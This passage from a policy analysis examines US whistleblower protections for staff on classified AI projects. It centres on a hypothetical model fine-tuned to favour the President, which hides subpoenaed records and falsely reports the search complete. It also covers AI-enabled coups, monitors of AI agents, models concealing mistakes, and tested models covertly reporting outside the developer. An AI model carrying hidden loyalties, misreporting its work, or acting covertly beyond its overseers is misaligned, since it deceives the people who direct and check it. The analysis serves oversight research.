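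Trade secrecy can also hide evidence of harm. Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that companies' property rights in their algorithms keep outsiders from examining them, and that whistleblower protection can help correct this. Federal trade secret law already protects someone who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. It does not extend that protection to reports of dangers that break no law, a gap criticized in the 2024 letter.

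### When the information is classified

None of these laws allows an employee to give classified information to anyone not authorized to receive it. The table shows how secrecy would change Owen's choices, assuming he is a covered employee.

| Recipient | SB 53 | Federal bill | If the information is classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supervisor or responsible colleague | Yes | Yes | Lawful only if they have clearance and a need to know |
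| California's Attorney General | Yes | Perhaps, as a law enforcement agency | Normally unlawful |
| A federal regulator or the Justice Department | Yes | Yes | Lawful only through an official with clearance and a need to know |
| A federal inspector general | Probably, as a "federal authority" | Not named, but perhaps a law enforcement agency | Lawful through an authorized channel |
| A member of Congress | Unclear | Yes | Disputed outside the 1998 procedure |
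| A journalist | No | No | Probably a crime |

Some of what Owen knows may not be classified. Under Obama's order, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. A flaw in a developer's commercial model does not become classified merely because an agency uses the same model. Owen could report the flaw to California's Attorney General if he revealed nothing about the agency's work, but he might find it hard to explain the danger without mentioning that work.

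SB 53's protection has two further limits for employees who do government work. The law excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a covered employee could not use that ground to report a dangerous but lawful federal project. It also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a contract forbade staff to contact state officials, they could therefore lose protection for reports to the Attorney General. They should still be protected from retaliation for reporting to a supervisor, because the developer could keep the agency's secrets without firing anyone.

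The federal bill protects only a "lawful act" and does not mention classified information, so Owen would have to look elsewhere to find out whether his disclosure was lawful. If he took classified evidence directly to a senator, the government could cite OLC's view that he needed authorization, and the developer could then argue that the bill did not protect him.

Both laws would still let Owen sue, since neither has the bar on judicial review that stops most intelligence employees. But the government could invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court. Owen must show that he reasonably believed he was reporting a danger, and the facts behind that belief may themselves be secret. A judge might dismiss the case if the parties could not argue it without risking disclosure. Owen would have a better chance if the developer accepted that his report qualified and disputed only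 why it fired him, because emails and performance reviews might settle that question without revealing secrets.

The case would be hardest to win if the agency had withdrawn Owen's clearance. The developer would say it could no longer employ him on the project, and under *Egan* a judge would probably refuse to examine the agency's reasons. Owen could argue that the developer had asked the agency to remove him. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), the federal appeals court in Washington allowed for a discrimination claim based on knowingly false reports to security officials. A court might apply the same reasoning to a developer that lied to get a whistleblower's clearance withdrawn, but probably not to one that reported a real security lapse out of spite.

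## Could staff inside a classified AI project report abuse?

The government already runs commercial AI models on classified networks, so an engineer in Owen's position is no longer far-fetched. The government has not announced a secret project to build its own model.

### What the government has set up so far

In May 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their models on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that the NSA uses AI models to look for security weaknesses in computer systems, and a report that Defense Department data has been used in fine-tuning, a late stage of training that adjusts how a model behaves.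 Someone trying to change a model's loyalties would probably do it at that stage.

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It requires the NSA director to use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order calls for rules on nondisclosure and insider risk during that access, but it creates no channel for people to report something wrong.

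Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security work. Its recipients include the Secretaries of War and Energy, the DNI and the CIA Director. In its summary, the White House promises that agencies will never use AI for unlawful surveillance of Americans, and makes commanders, directors and agency heads accountable for keeping that promise. An employee who distrusts her agency head can therefore cite this standard in a complaint, but she has no new channel for reporting abuse.

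On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, who had become DNI in August, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). According to Trump's statement, its four leaders coordinate federal work on AI and report to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (ETV Bharat, *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). The Force will not operate as a research laboratory (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*).

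The Force adopted a charter on October 15 that gave it 120 days to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, will build a system for AI labs to report hacks, breaches and similar problems. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, describes the Force as focused on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. On December 3 its members agreed with six companies on dates for setting up internal controls and hiring outside auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). As publicly described, these arrangements are between the government and companies, and they don't give an individual engineer a way to report her managers.

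### One discovery, four employers

The rest of this section considers a hypothetical case in which the government brings its most advanced AI work into a single secret project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of intellectual work. The paper takes no position on whether such a project is likely or wise.

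Nadia, an engineer on the project, is checking the data her team uses to fine-tune a model. She finds thousands of examples that reward the model for putting the President's personal interests ahead of the law, so she tests the model. When she asks it to collect records for a lawful subpoena about an ordinary official, it returns all the relevant records. When the subpoena concerns the President's family business, it leaves out the damaging records and reports that the search is complete.

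If Nadia works for the NSA, she can take this evidence to a supervisor, the agency's director, its IG, the Defense Department's IG, the ICIG or the DNI. She can also ask an IG to send it to the intelligence committees as an urgent concern. Sections 3234 and 3341(j) forbid the NSA to punish her through her job or clearance, but the agency decides whether it has done so. The urgent-concern procedure is most likely to fail at the IG's first ruling, because it ends if the IG decides the training is not an urgent concern.

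If she works for an AI company on an NSA contract, she may tell the same officials, as well as managers in her own company who have the right access. The same bans on reprisal apply, but the company has a defense if the NSA ordered it to remove her and left it no choice. Trump's June memorandum tells agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). One employee's complaint is unlikely to count as a pattern, but a company with several government contracts might still quietly move her to other work without being ordered to.

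Nadia has stronger rights if her company trains the model for a Defense Department research office outside the IC. Section 4701 of title 10 of the U.S. Code protects contractors' employees who report a breach of law or an abuse of authority connected with a Defense Department contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They may report to any IG, a member of Congress, the Government Accountability Office, the Justice Department, the officials who oversee the contract, or managers in the company who handle misconduct. If the company punishes her, she can complain to the Defense Department's IG. If the department denies her a remedy or doesn't order one within 210 days, she can sue the company in federal court and get a jury trial.

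Section 4701 has two weaknesses in secret work. When Congress strengthened the law in 2013, it specified that the changes gave no new right to disclose classified information, so Nadia's safest recipient is still the department's IG. The Justice Department is also a less private choice than it looks, because its own AI task force, announced in November, is its main point of contact with Clayton's Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

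The other weakness is an exception for intelligence work. Section 4701 does not protect an intelligence contractor's staff if their report relates to an intelligence agency's activity, or if they discovered the problem while doing work for such an agency. A large AI company may well have contracts for both intelligence and other work. If the NSA also uses the model, the company could argue that Nadia's report relates to the NSA's activity. If that argument succeeded, she would have to rely on section 3234, which gives her no right to sue.

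The Energy Department's laboratories are another plausible home for part of the project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests one of them, Sandia, for developing ways to verify international AI agreements. Contractors run nearly all of these laboratories, so a scientist there is usually a contractor's employee. Section 4712 of title 41 gives them much the same rights as section 4701, with the same exception for intelligence work. (Hastings-Woodhouse describes contractor protection in general as a pilot scheme that Congress made permanent in 2016. That is the history of section 4712, and Defense Department contractors had permanent protection before it.)

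In 1999 Congress created a better channel for laboratory staff who work on the Energy Department's defense activities, a whistleblower program that expressly covers classified evidence. They may give that evidence to the department's IG, the FBI, members of the congressional committees that oversee the work, or committee staff with the right clearance. The IG advises them on how to protect the secrets, whereas Nadia would need the DNI's directions if she worked for the NSA and used the ICIG. The program's limit to defense activities is the likely problem, because if the department called the project basic science, its lawyers could argue that the program did not apply.

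| Nadia's employer | Safest recipients for classified evidence | Protection against reprisal | Likely point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA | The NSA's or Defense Department's IG or the ICIG, then the intelligence committees | Sections 3234 and 3341(j), with no right to sue | The IG rules that the matter is not urgent |
| An AI company on an NSA contract | The same IGs, and company managers with access | The same bans, with an exception for agency orders | The company moves her to protect its contracts |
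| A Defense Department contractor outside the IC | The department's IG | Section 4701, with a jury trial, and section 3341(j) | The company says her report concerns intelligence work |
| An Energy Department laboratory, on defense work | The department's IG, the FBI, or members and cleared staff of its oversight committees | The 1999 program, section 4712 and section 3341(j) | The department says the project is not defense work |

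In all four cases, the government could also withdraw her clearance. Courts are unlikely to review that decision, so she might not get back onto the project even if she had the right to sue her employer.

### Is training a model an intelligence activity?

An urgent concern has to involve the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity, and it is not obvious that training a general-purpose AI model counts as one. In 2019, OLC took "intelligence activity" to mean work that the IC carries out. Nadia's discovery probably qualifies if the NSA is training the model itself. It is less clear that it qualifies if a company trains the model for the Defense Department and the NSA is one of several users. In that case, an IG might say that Nadia has found a defect in a supplier's product.

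She can improve her chances by describing what the model does in intelligence work. If analysts use it to search intercepted messages and it hides the ones that embarrass the President, it damages an intelligence operation no matter who trained it. She should also mention any intelligence funding. The IG who receives the complaint has the final say within the executive branch, so the first few paragraphs may matter a lot.

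Even if the IG rules against her, section 3234 still protects her for making the report.

### How officials could change which law applies

Staff on a project outside the IC could lose the protection of the 1989 Act if the President changed the project's status. Suppose the government puts the project in a new office of the Commerce Department and hires Nadia as a civil servant. At first the Act protects her, and she can use its tribunal and appeal to a federal court. But section 2302(a)(2)(C)(ii) of title 5 lets the President exclude the office from the Act by determining that its principal function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

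Congress limited this power in two ways. First, the President must make the determination before the personnel action that the employee is challenging. The President can still make it after the employee complains, which weakens the limit. If Nadia reports on Monday, the President could exclude her office on Tuesday and her managers could fire her on Wednesday.

The other limit is the requirement about the office's principal function. Building AI models does not meet it on any ordinary reading, but the statute says "as determined by the President", and judges may hesitate to overrule him. Labor law gives the President a similar power over agencies whose "primary function" is intelligence, investigative or national security work. In March 2025 Trump used it to end collective bargaining at agencies including the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Environmental Protection Agency. That power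 is broader because it covers national security work in general, but his use of it suggests that a President might interpret "principal function" broadly too.

After exclusion, Nadia would still have some protection, because Section 3234 applies the intelligence agencies' ban on reprisal to any body that the President has excluded in this way. However, she would lose access to the tribunal and the court, and the head of her own department would decide her claim.

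Contractors could lose more. Under section 3003 of title 50, the DNI and the head of a department can jointly make one of its offices part of the IC without having to show that intelligence is the office's principal function. Section 4701 or 4712 would then no longer protect the office's contractors. Section 3234 might not protect them either, because it covers only the six agencies it names and bodies that the President has excluded from the 1989 Act. On a literal reading, an engineer working for one of those contractors could lose her federal protection against job retaliation and have nothing to replace it. Officials would have to cause this deliberately or carelessly, but Congress could prevent it by extending section 3234 to every part of the IC.

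An administration could argue both that Nadia's office exists mainly to do intelligence, which would exclude her from the 1989 Act, and that this particular training run is not an intelligence activity, which would block the urgent-concern procedure. The two claims are consistent, since intelligence agencies also do work that is not intelligence.

### Watchdogs without access

The ICIG has a legal right to information in any compartment. The Defense Department's IG is in a weaker position because the Secretary of Defense can stop it from investigating intelligence matters or sensitive operational plans if he thinks this is necessary to protect national security. Congress must be told within 30 days if he does so.

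Congress divides access to classified programs among its committees. The Defense Department reports its special access programs to the armed services and appropriations committees. For the most sensitive ones, the Secretary can waive the usual report and inform only the chair and senior minority member of each committee. If the NSA ran Nadia's project as one of these programs, the 1998 procedure would send her complaint to the intelligence committees, whose members might never have heard of the project. They could demand a briefing but may learn little from it, as the redacted copies of the 2025 complaint showed.

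Documents would not be enough, because Nadia's best evidence is how the model behaves. An investigator can check this only by running her test on the same version of the model, probably on the project's own computers. A manager who heard about the complaint could retrain the model overnight and truthfully say it no longer behaved as she described. The ICIG's investigators already struggle to get files from the agencies they investigate, and they would have the same trouble getting access to a model. Hastings-Woodhouse also doubts that existing IGs have the expertise to examine one.

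Nadia can reduce this risk. Her complaint should identify the model version, the location of the training files and the exact questions she asked, so that the IG can order the project to preserve them. She must not take copies of the files home.

### When the project's leader also gives the guidance

If the IG finds the matter urgent but does not find Nadia's complaint credible, she needs security guidance before she can approach the committees. If she used the ICIG, that guidance comes from Clayton. The 2025 complaint reached Congress only after the whistleblower had waited months for such guidance from Gabbard. If a centralized AI project reported to the Super Intelligence Force, Clayton would be deciding how Congress could hear about his own work, while answering on AI to the President, whom the model favors. He does not run a secret AI project, and nobody has accused him of anything like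 what Nadia found.

If staff used the Defense Department's IG, the decision would fall to the Secretary of Defense, and one of his under secretaries, Emil Michael, is a vice chair of the Force. The statute's conflict-of-interest rule does not help much, because it sends a complaint about the NSA's director to the DNI and the Secretary. The seven-day limit in the Senate's 2027 intelligence bill would not help much either, because it does not apply to the Secretary.

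### When a danger looks like a policy disagreement

Nadia's managers would probably say that they were training a model to obey the elected commander in chief, not to break the law. The White House summary of the June memorandum calls for AI that is "steerable" and "controllable", under a chain of command that runs through the President. An engineer who objects to this in general has a policy disagreement, which the definition of an urgent concern excludes.

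The two-subpoena test makes Nadia's complaint different. The legal duty was the same each time, and the model's behavior changed only when the President's interests were involved. An agency may choose how its models follow orders, but it cannot lawfully adopt a policy of hiding records from a valid subpoena. She should therefore lead with the test and leave out her views on presidential power.

Nadia would find it harder to report that the model was dangerous. Suppose she had found that it sometimes concealed its mistakes from testers, and she feared that a more capable version would escape the project's control. Her managers agree that it conceals mistakes but think the risk is small. The contractor laws protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger", which Hastings-Woodhouse points out may be difficult to show when experts disagree so widely about the size and timing of AI risks.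 Nadia needs only a reasonable belief that such a danger exists, but a manager could still call her fear speculation.

A staff member would be safer reporting a broken rule, such as a skipped safety test or a false statement to Congress about test results. This gives Congress a reason to require written safety rules for any classified AI project, beyond their effect on safety. Staff could then report a breach without proving that a disaster was likely.

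### Government staff compared with company staff

Defenders of the present system can argue that Nadia has better options than most people who build AI. Suppose a private company secretly trained its commercial model to favor its chief executive. An employee who found out might not be able to identify a law the company had broken, and California's frontier AI law lets only some employees report a danger that breaks no law. At the NSA, Nadia can report an abuse of authority, even if it is not a crime, to an IG who has a legal right to the training files. Two congressional committees also oversee her agency.

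This argument is good on where Nadia may report but less convincing on what happens to her afterwards, because a company employee may be able to take a retaliation claim to court and Nadia cannot. An NSA engineer is probably better off than her counterpart in a company if she has strong evidence and a cooperative IG, and probably worse off if her IG is afraid of the President.

The other argument for caution is that a leak from such a project could do serious harm. Pistillo and colleagues note that models on government networks may have detailed knowledge of agencies' cyber defenses and their weaknesses. If someone stole a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the government could never get them back. A foreign agent inside the project might also pose as a whistleblower to get secrets out.

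These risks justify strict rules about who receives a report and how it is sent, but they are a much weaker reason to limit who may make one. Nadia does not need to hand over the weights, since a cleared investigator can find the model from her description. A safe channel might also prevent leaks, because an engineer with no lawful way to report is more likely to call a journalist.

### Proposals for channels inside the project

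Hastings-Woodhouse proposes several safeguards for a government AGI project, mainly to prevent accidents and the misuse of models. Her paper leaves the concentration of power out of scope, so she did not set out to solve Nadia's problem. But a government could adopt these safeguards and then claim that staff had every channel they needed, so the safeguards are worth testing against the four structural obstacles.

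| Proposal | The project is not an "intelligence activity" | Officials change which law applies | The watchdog lacks access | The official giving guidance runs the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent channel | Helps: staff can use it anyway | No help | Helps: reviewers are insiders | Helps only inside the project |
| Broader whistleblower laws | No help | No help unless they cover intelligence staff | No help | No help |
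| Board created by Congress | Helps | No help | Helps: access comes with the job | Helps if staff may go to it directly |
| Special inspector general | Helps if responsible for the whole project | No help | Helps if the law guarantees access | Helps if it can give the guidance |
| Emergency messages | Helps | No help | Helps those on the list of recipients | No help unless Congress is on the list |

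The dissent channel would follow a process at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical objection. Panel members ideally come from outside the employee's chain of command, and the employee can appeal. A surrogate can present the case to keep the employee anonymous. Hastings-Woodhouse would open the channel to contractors and might use the project's internal auditors as the panel.

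This would suit Nadia's worry about the model that conceals mistakes, because the panel would understand her evidence and already have access to it. It would be much less suitable for reporting the loyalty training, since the auditors might answer to the people who ordered that training. A surrogate also wouldn't hide her identity for long if only five people had opened those training files. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that the Office of Special Counsel calls it "untested" whether whistleblower law protects people who use dissent channels.

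She therefore proposes that Congress add dissent channels to the 1989 Act and the contractor laws. She also suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, which would help engineers who see a danger but cannot say when it will arrive. But the 1989 Act and the contractor laws exclude intelligence work, so these changes would not help Nadia, whether the NSA employed her directly or through a contractor. To help her, Congress would also have to amend section 3234.

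The proposed Board would have more power. Congress would authorize it to approve or block the training of larger models and their use inside the project. Its members would be technical experts with the same access to data centers, information and staff as contractors on site. One template for it is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, no more than three from one party. The President nominates and the Senate confirms them.

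The Board's access would largely solve the compartment problem, but Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the Board to technical safety as far as possible. Nadia could argue that a model trained to deceive investigators is unsafe for everyone, but her managers could reply that it is a political question whose orders a model follows. The Board might also struggle to stand up to the President, since in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several independent agencies while they challenged their removal in court.

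A special inspector general comes closest to meeting Nadia's needs. Congress created such offices for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and for the bank rescue that followed the 2008 financial crisis. One for AI could hire people able to test a model. Congress would need to guarantee it access to the models and to every compartment in the project, and let it tell staff how to brief the committees securely. The Energy Department's 1999 program is a precedent for that last power. The President could still fire the special inspector general, so staff would also need a way to reach Congress without going through that office.

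Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed emergency message system could provide it if Congress made one change. Since 1959 the government has used a system called CRITIC to send urgent warnings to the President and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one. She proposes a version for warnings about dangerous AI capabilities that would message the President and teams inside the project at the same time. As designed, her system would send Nadia's complaint straight to the person the model favors. If Congress added the leaders of the intelligence committees to the list, they would receive the complaint at the same moment, and no agency head could hold it back. The executive branch would object, on the grounds that OLC set out in 1996.

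She would also let any worried staff member halt a training run through a designated colleague, though a longer pause would need senior approval. Nadia might use this to stop her managers from overwriting the evidence, but she would have to explain herself to the project's own compliance team almost immediately, perhaps within the hour.

Hastings-Woodhouse directly considers one abuse of power, an "internal coup" in which a group of insiders uses AI to seize power. She wants the project to plan for this and suggests that the response might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. The President commands the military and, under her design, can also halt training. This arrangement works if the plotters are engineers or generals, but if the President benefits from the coup, the plan needs someone outside the executive branch whom staff can lawfully warn.

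## Does automating the work remove the witnesses?

Nadia found the loyalty training because checking the data was her job. If an AI agent had done the checking, perhaps only the officials who ordered the training would have known about it. In that case, better channels and stronger reprisal laws would not have helped, because nobody with a reason to object would have seen anything to report.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a general version of this problem in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a few people could use advanced AI to seize power. Their argument has four steps:

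- Large abuses of power have needed many people's cooperation. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers.
- Some of those people refuse orders they consider illegitimate, or report them.
- AI systems that surpass human experts could replace them in government, in armies and in AI development itself.
- Leaders could make these systems loyal to themselves, so that the systems carry out orders a human would have refused.

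If all four are true, a leader could commit an abuse that nobody outside a small circle knows about or can stop.

### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

Rulers need cooperation, but people who cooperate do not always report abuses. A large workforce protects the public only against abuses that its members recognize. Many people in government knew about the NSA's bulk collection of phone records before Snowden's leak, and many of them presumably thought it was legal.

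Automation can also make refusal ineffective, since a refusal stops a leader only if he needs that person's labor. Reporting requires only someone who can see what is happening, so a project could automate all its engineering and still have witnesses if it kept people to observe the work.

The claim about loyalty is the most open to doubt. Forethought expects pressure on developers to build AI that obeys the law and not just the boss. But leaders have the authority to demand obedience, it is hard to specify what AI should do when officials disagree about what is legal, and fewer people check during a crisis. One of the study's scenarios doesn't need a conspirator. A company trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction, after managers argue that further ethical limits would harm productivity. Giving the next model a hidden loyalty may not be illegal,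 so the system would do it if asked.

Witnesses matter most for hidden loyalties of this kind. In 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to put one into a prominent model without anyone noticing, because doing so took so much technical work. Once AI does that work, an executive could order it without involving anyone else, and each loyal model could build the same loyalty into its successor. Forethought concedes that detection methods will also improve, but outside auditors may have weaker AI than the project they audit, or too little access to it.

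### How many witnesses are enough?

If each of n witnesses independently reports with probability p, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 2 percent, that chance is over 99.9 percent with 500 witnesses, about 64 percent with 50 and about 10 percent with five. The 2 percent is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many people have seen abuses and kept quiet.

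A project could automate most of its work with almost no loss of protection, then lose nearly all of that protection by automating the rest. Cutting 500 witnesses to 200 lowers the chance only to 98 percent, and 100 witnesses still give 87 percent.

Among other things, the formula ignores that investigators often want a second witness, which small groups rarely have, and that witnesses influence each other. For example, suppose that in half of all projects people are too frightened ever to report, while in the other half each witness reports with probability 4 percent. The average probability is still 2 percent.

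| Witnesses | At least one reports | At least two report | At least one reports, if half of all projects are too frightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 50% |
| 50 | 64% | 26% | 44% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.4% | 9% |

Shared fear lowers the chance of a report most in large groups, because adding people who are also afraid doesn't make a report more likely. If real projects are like this, 500 witnesses were never as good a safeguard as the simple formula suggests, and automation removes less protection. It still cuts the chance that someone reports from 50 percent to 9 percent. Colleagues can also encourage each other to report. An engineer who isn't sure what she saw may report it after talking to a colleague, which she can't do if she works alone with AI agents.

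Leaders also choose who stays. Suppose 400 of the 500 would never report anything and the other 100 would each report with probability 10 percent, so the average is again 2 percent. If a leader needs all 500, at least one person will almost certainly report. But a leader who needs only five, and can tell who is loyal, can pick them all from the 400, which reduces the chance of a report to zero. Real leaders can't judge loyalty that well, but automation lets them be much more selective. Selection for loyalty is therefore the strongest support for Forethought's conclusion.

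In secret work, n may have been small even before automation, because it counts only the people who saw the abuse. If only five people could open Nadia's training files, the project's other staff were never witnesses, and automating their jobs would not make a report less likely. Removing one of the five would lower the chance of a report from 9.6 percent to 7.8, whereas removing one of 500 witnesses would make no noticeable difference.

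The people who supervise AI agents may be better witnesses than the staff they replace. An engineer who cleaned one batch of data might never learn what it was for, while the supervisor of a whole training run probably would. But if five supervisors replaced 500 engineers, each would need an 87 percent chance of reporting to give the same protection, which is a lot to expect of people the leader picked.

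A small group also makes it easy to guess who complained. Only 13 percent of the well-known whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied reported anonymously, but those who stayed silent may have been the ones who needed anonymity.

### Who sees the work now

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. Claude "led" 26 percent of this work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude counts as leading a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

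The measurement is fairly rough. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator rated the level of automation, so Anthropic relied on its own AI to judge how much work its AI does.

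A supervised task still has a potential witness, so the 26 percent does not mean that a quarter of the witnesses have gone. But a supervisor may see only part of the work. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, published in October, says that agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and that each engineer was producing about five times as many code changes as six months earlier. One engineer described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". People were still making many of the decisions, though. Agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*.

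Anthropic's staff tripled in a year, so it probably has more potential witnesses than before. But junior employees fell from 27 percent of technical hires to 9 percent. Engineers tend to give AI routine work, and a lot of data checking is routine.

Businesses' experience with AI suggests that automation will remove witnesses mainly through unfilled posts. Anthropic interviewed 58 business customers for a study published in November. Only two had seen employees lose jobs to automation, but about two-thirds had cut hiring because of AI, according to a Japanese report, Head Topics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*. Ten had hired more. Leaving a post unfilled removes a potential witness without creating a laid-off employee who has a reason to talk.

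More recently, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. On November 5 it reported that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR thought the true speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. People remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant, but METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. OpenAI describes a similar stage, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction.

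These figures make the replacement step in Forethought's argument more plausible than it was in 2025, but they don't show that AI has replaced the people who could expose an abuse. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic has sketched a future in which 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. By the simple calculation, a report would still be likely with 100 witnesses, but not if only five of them could see a particular training run.

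Insiders still speak out. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026. In September, an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). These examples are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about p. Someone who signs a letter acts alongside a thousand others and need not reveal a secret. Nadia would have to report a particular abuse alone, and could go to prison if she chose the wrong recipient.

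### Records instead of witnesses

Automation can also create evidence. A human conspirator can give an order aloud and leave no record, but an order to an AI agent is normally text that a computer can store. With a complete log, an investigator could learn who asked for Nadia's training examples and when, without relying on anyone's memory.

At Anthropic, an automated monitor checks every action by the company's AI agents before they carry it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examines the work afterwards. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person.

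A system like this may not catch a leader's abuse. An agent that builds a hidden loyalty because its boss asked for one is following instructions, so a monitor designed to detect disobedience might not flag it. Even if the monitor flagged the transcript, the human reviewing it would work for the same boss.

Logs can replace a witness only if they are complete, the leader cannot alter them, and someone independent can read them. Forethought proposes measures for each of these. Reviewers would look for patterns across many sessions, with information about each user's job, since one session may look innocent. Auditors would get the training data, the code and its change history. The project would also compute a digital fingerprint, a short code, from each finished model's weights and store it in several safe places.

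If a manager heard of a complaint and retrained the model overnight, the new model would no longer match the fingerprint. That mismatch would prove only that someone had changed the model, so the inspector general would still need a copy of the old version to repeat Nadia's two-subpoena test.

Investigators would also need AI to search so many records, and if there were a single national project, the most capable AI would be the project's own. Forethought warns that this AI might share the hidden loyalty it was supposed to find. An inspector general would do better to use another developer's model, even if it were weaker, but a government that had merged all its advanced AI work into one project might not have a good alternative.

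### Could an AI system be the witness?

Forethought suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent people if anyone asks for help with a coup. An agent ordered to write Nadia's training examples might refuse and notify an inspector general. If agents did this reliably, automation could make an abuse harder to hide, because a leader would have no workers willing to keep quiet.

In tests, some models have tried to report wrongdoing without anyone setting up a channel. Pistillo and colleagues list whistleblowing among the behaviors observed in tests, citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They use the term for covert attempts to report information without telling the developer or the organization using the model. They caution that behavior in a controlled adversarial test may not carry over to real use. The tests are therefore evidence that a model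 can attempt a report, but they are a poor basis for expecting one in a classified project.

To rely on such reports, a project would have to know how often the model reports real abuse and how often it reports innocent work. Even a low rate of false reports could overwhelm investigators. Suppose a project's agents do a million tasks a week, ten of which contribute to abuse. A model that reports 90 percent of abusive tasks and 0.1 percent of innocent ones would send nine true reports and about 1,000 false ones each week. The ICIG's office received seven urgent-concern complaints in six months, and could not investigate a thousand a week. Grouping related alerts would help, but someone would still have to decide which to drop.

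People could also manipulate the model. An official might plant false evidence to make it accuse a rival, or divide an abuse into tasks that each look harmless. Forethought adds that leaders could use AI to write justifications that persuade other AI systems to cooperate. A human engineer can be fooled too, but she can ask a colleague or notice that her manager seems nervous.

If 30,000 agents are copies of one model, they may count in the formula as closer to one witness than to 30,000 independent ones, though that witness would see a great deal. A trick that works on one copy will probably work on most of them, and a leader who retrains the model can silence them all at once.

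The law has no clear place for an AI system as a witness. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that what current machines could do is, strictly speaking, closer to auditing, and that the definition of whistleblowing may have to change to include them. It also asks whether the law would protect engineers who set up an automated system to pass on information, and who would be liable for a wrongful report by the system. The US urgent-concern procedure is for employees and contractors, and an AI system is neither. An inspector general could probably treat its alert as a lead, but a person might have to file the complaint to start the procedure's deadlines.

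The security objection is more serious. Pistillo and colleagues treat whistleblowing by a model on a government network as an insider risk, because a model that sent classified information to an unauthorized recipient would be leaking it. They want agencies to test for this behavior, monitor models continuously and block harmful actions. They are right about a model that chooses its own recipient, because the model may be mistaken and a leak can't be undone.

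An alert to an inspector general over a classified network carries much less risk, because the recipient is authorized and known to the agency in advance. But security staff who train models never to report anything outside the chain of command would remove this option along with the dangerous forms of reporting. Any rule against AI leaks should therefore explicitly exempt an approved channel.

### Requiring people to stay

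A simpler answer is to require a minimum number of human staff. Forethought recommends that different human teams control different stages of development even after AI could do all of it, and that several people review the code. If each witness had an illustrative 2 percent chance of reporting, a project would need 114 witnesses for a 90 percent chance of at least one report. But a minimum headcount would do little if most of those people worked in jobs such as cooling, where they would be unlikely to see misconduct. It would be better to specify what people must see, for instance by requiring staff from two separate teams to approve every set of fine-tuning data.

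Security officials can use the same formula against this idea. If each person with access has a 0.1 percent chance of being a foreign spy, the chance of at least one spy is 11 percent among 114 people and 39 percent among 500. These numbers are also only illustrative, but giving more people access does conflict with security. A project can reduce the conflict by letting reviewers examine the training data and run tests without giving them the weights, so that they could not steal the model, though they would still learn secrets.

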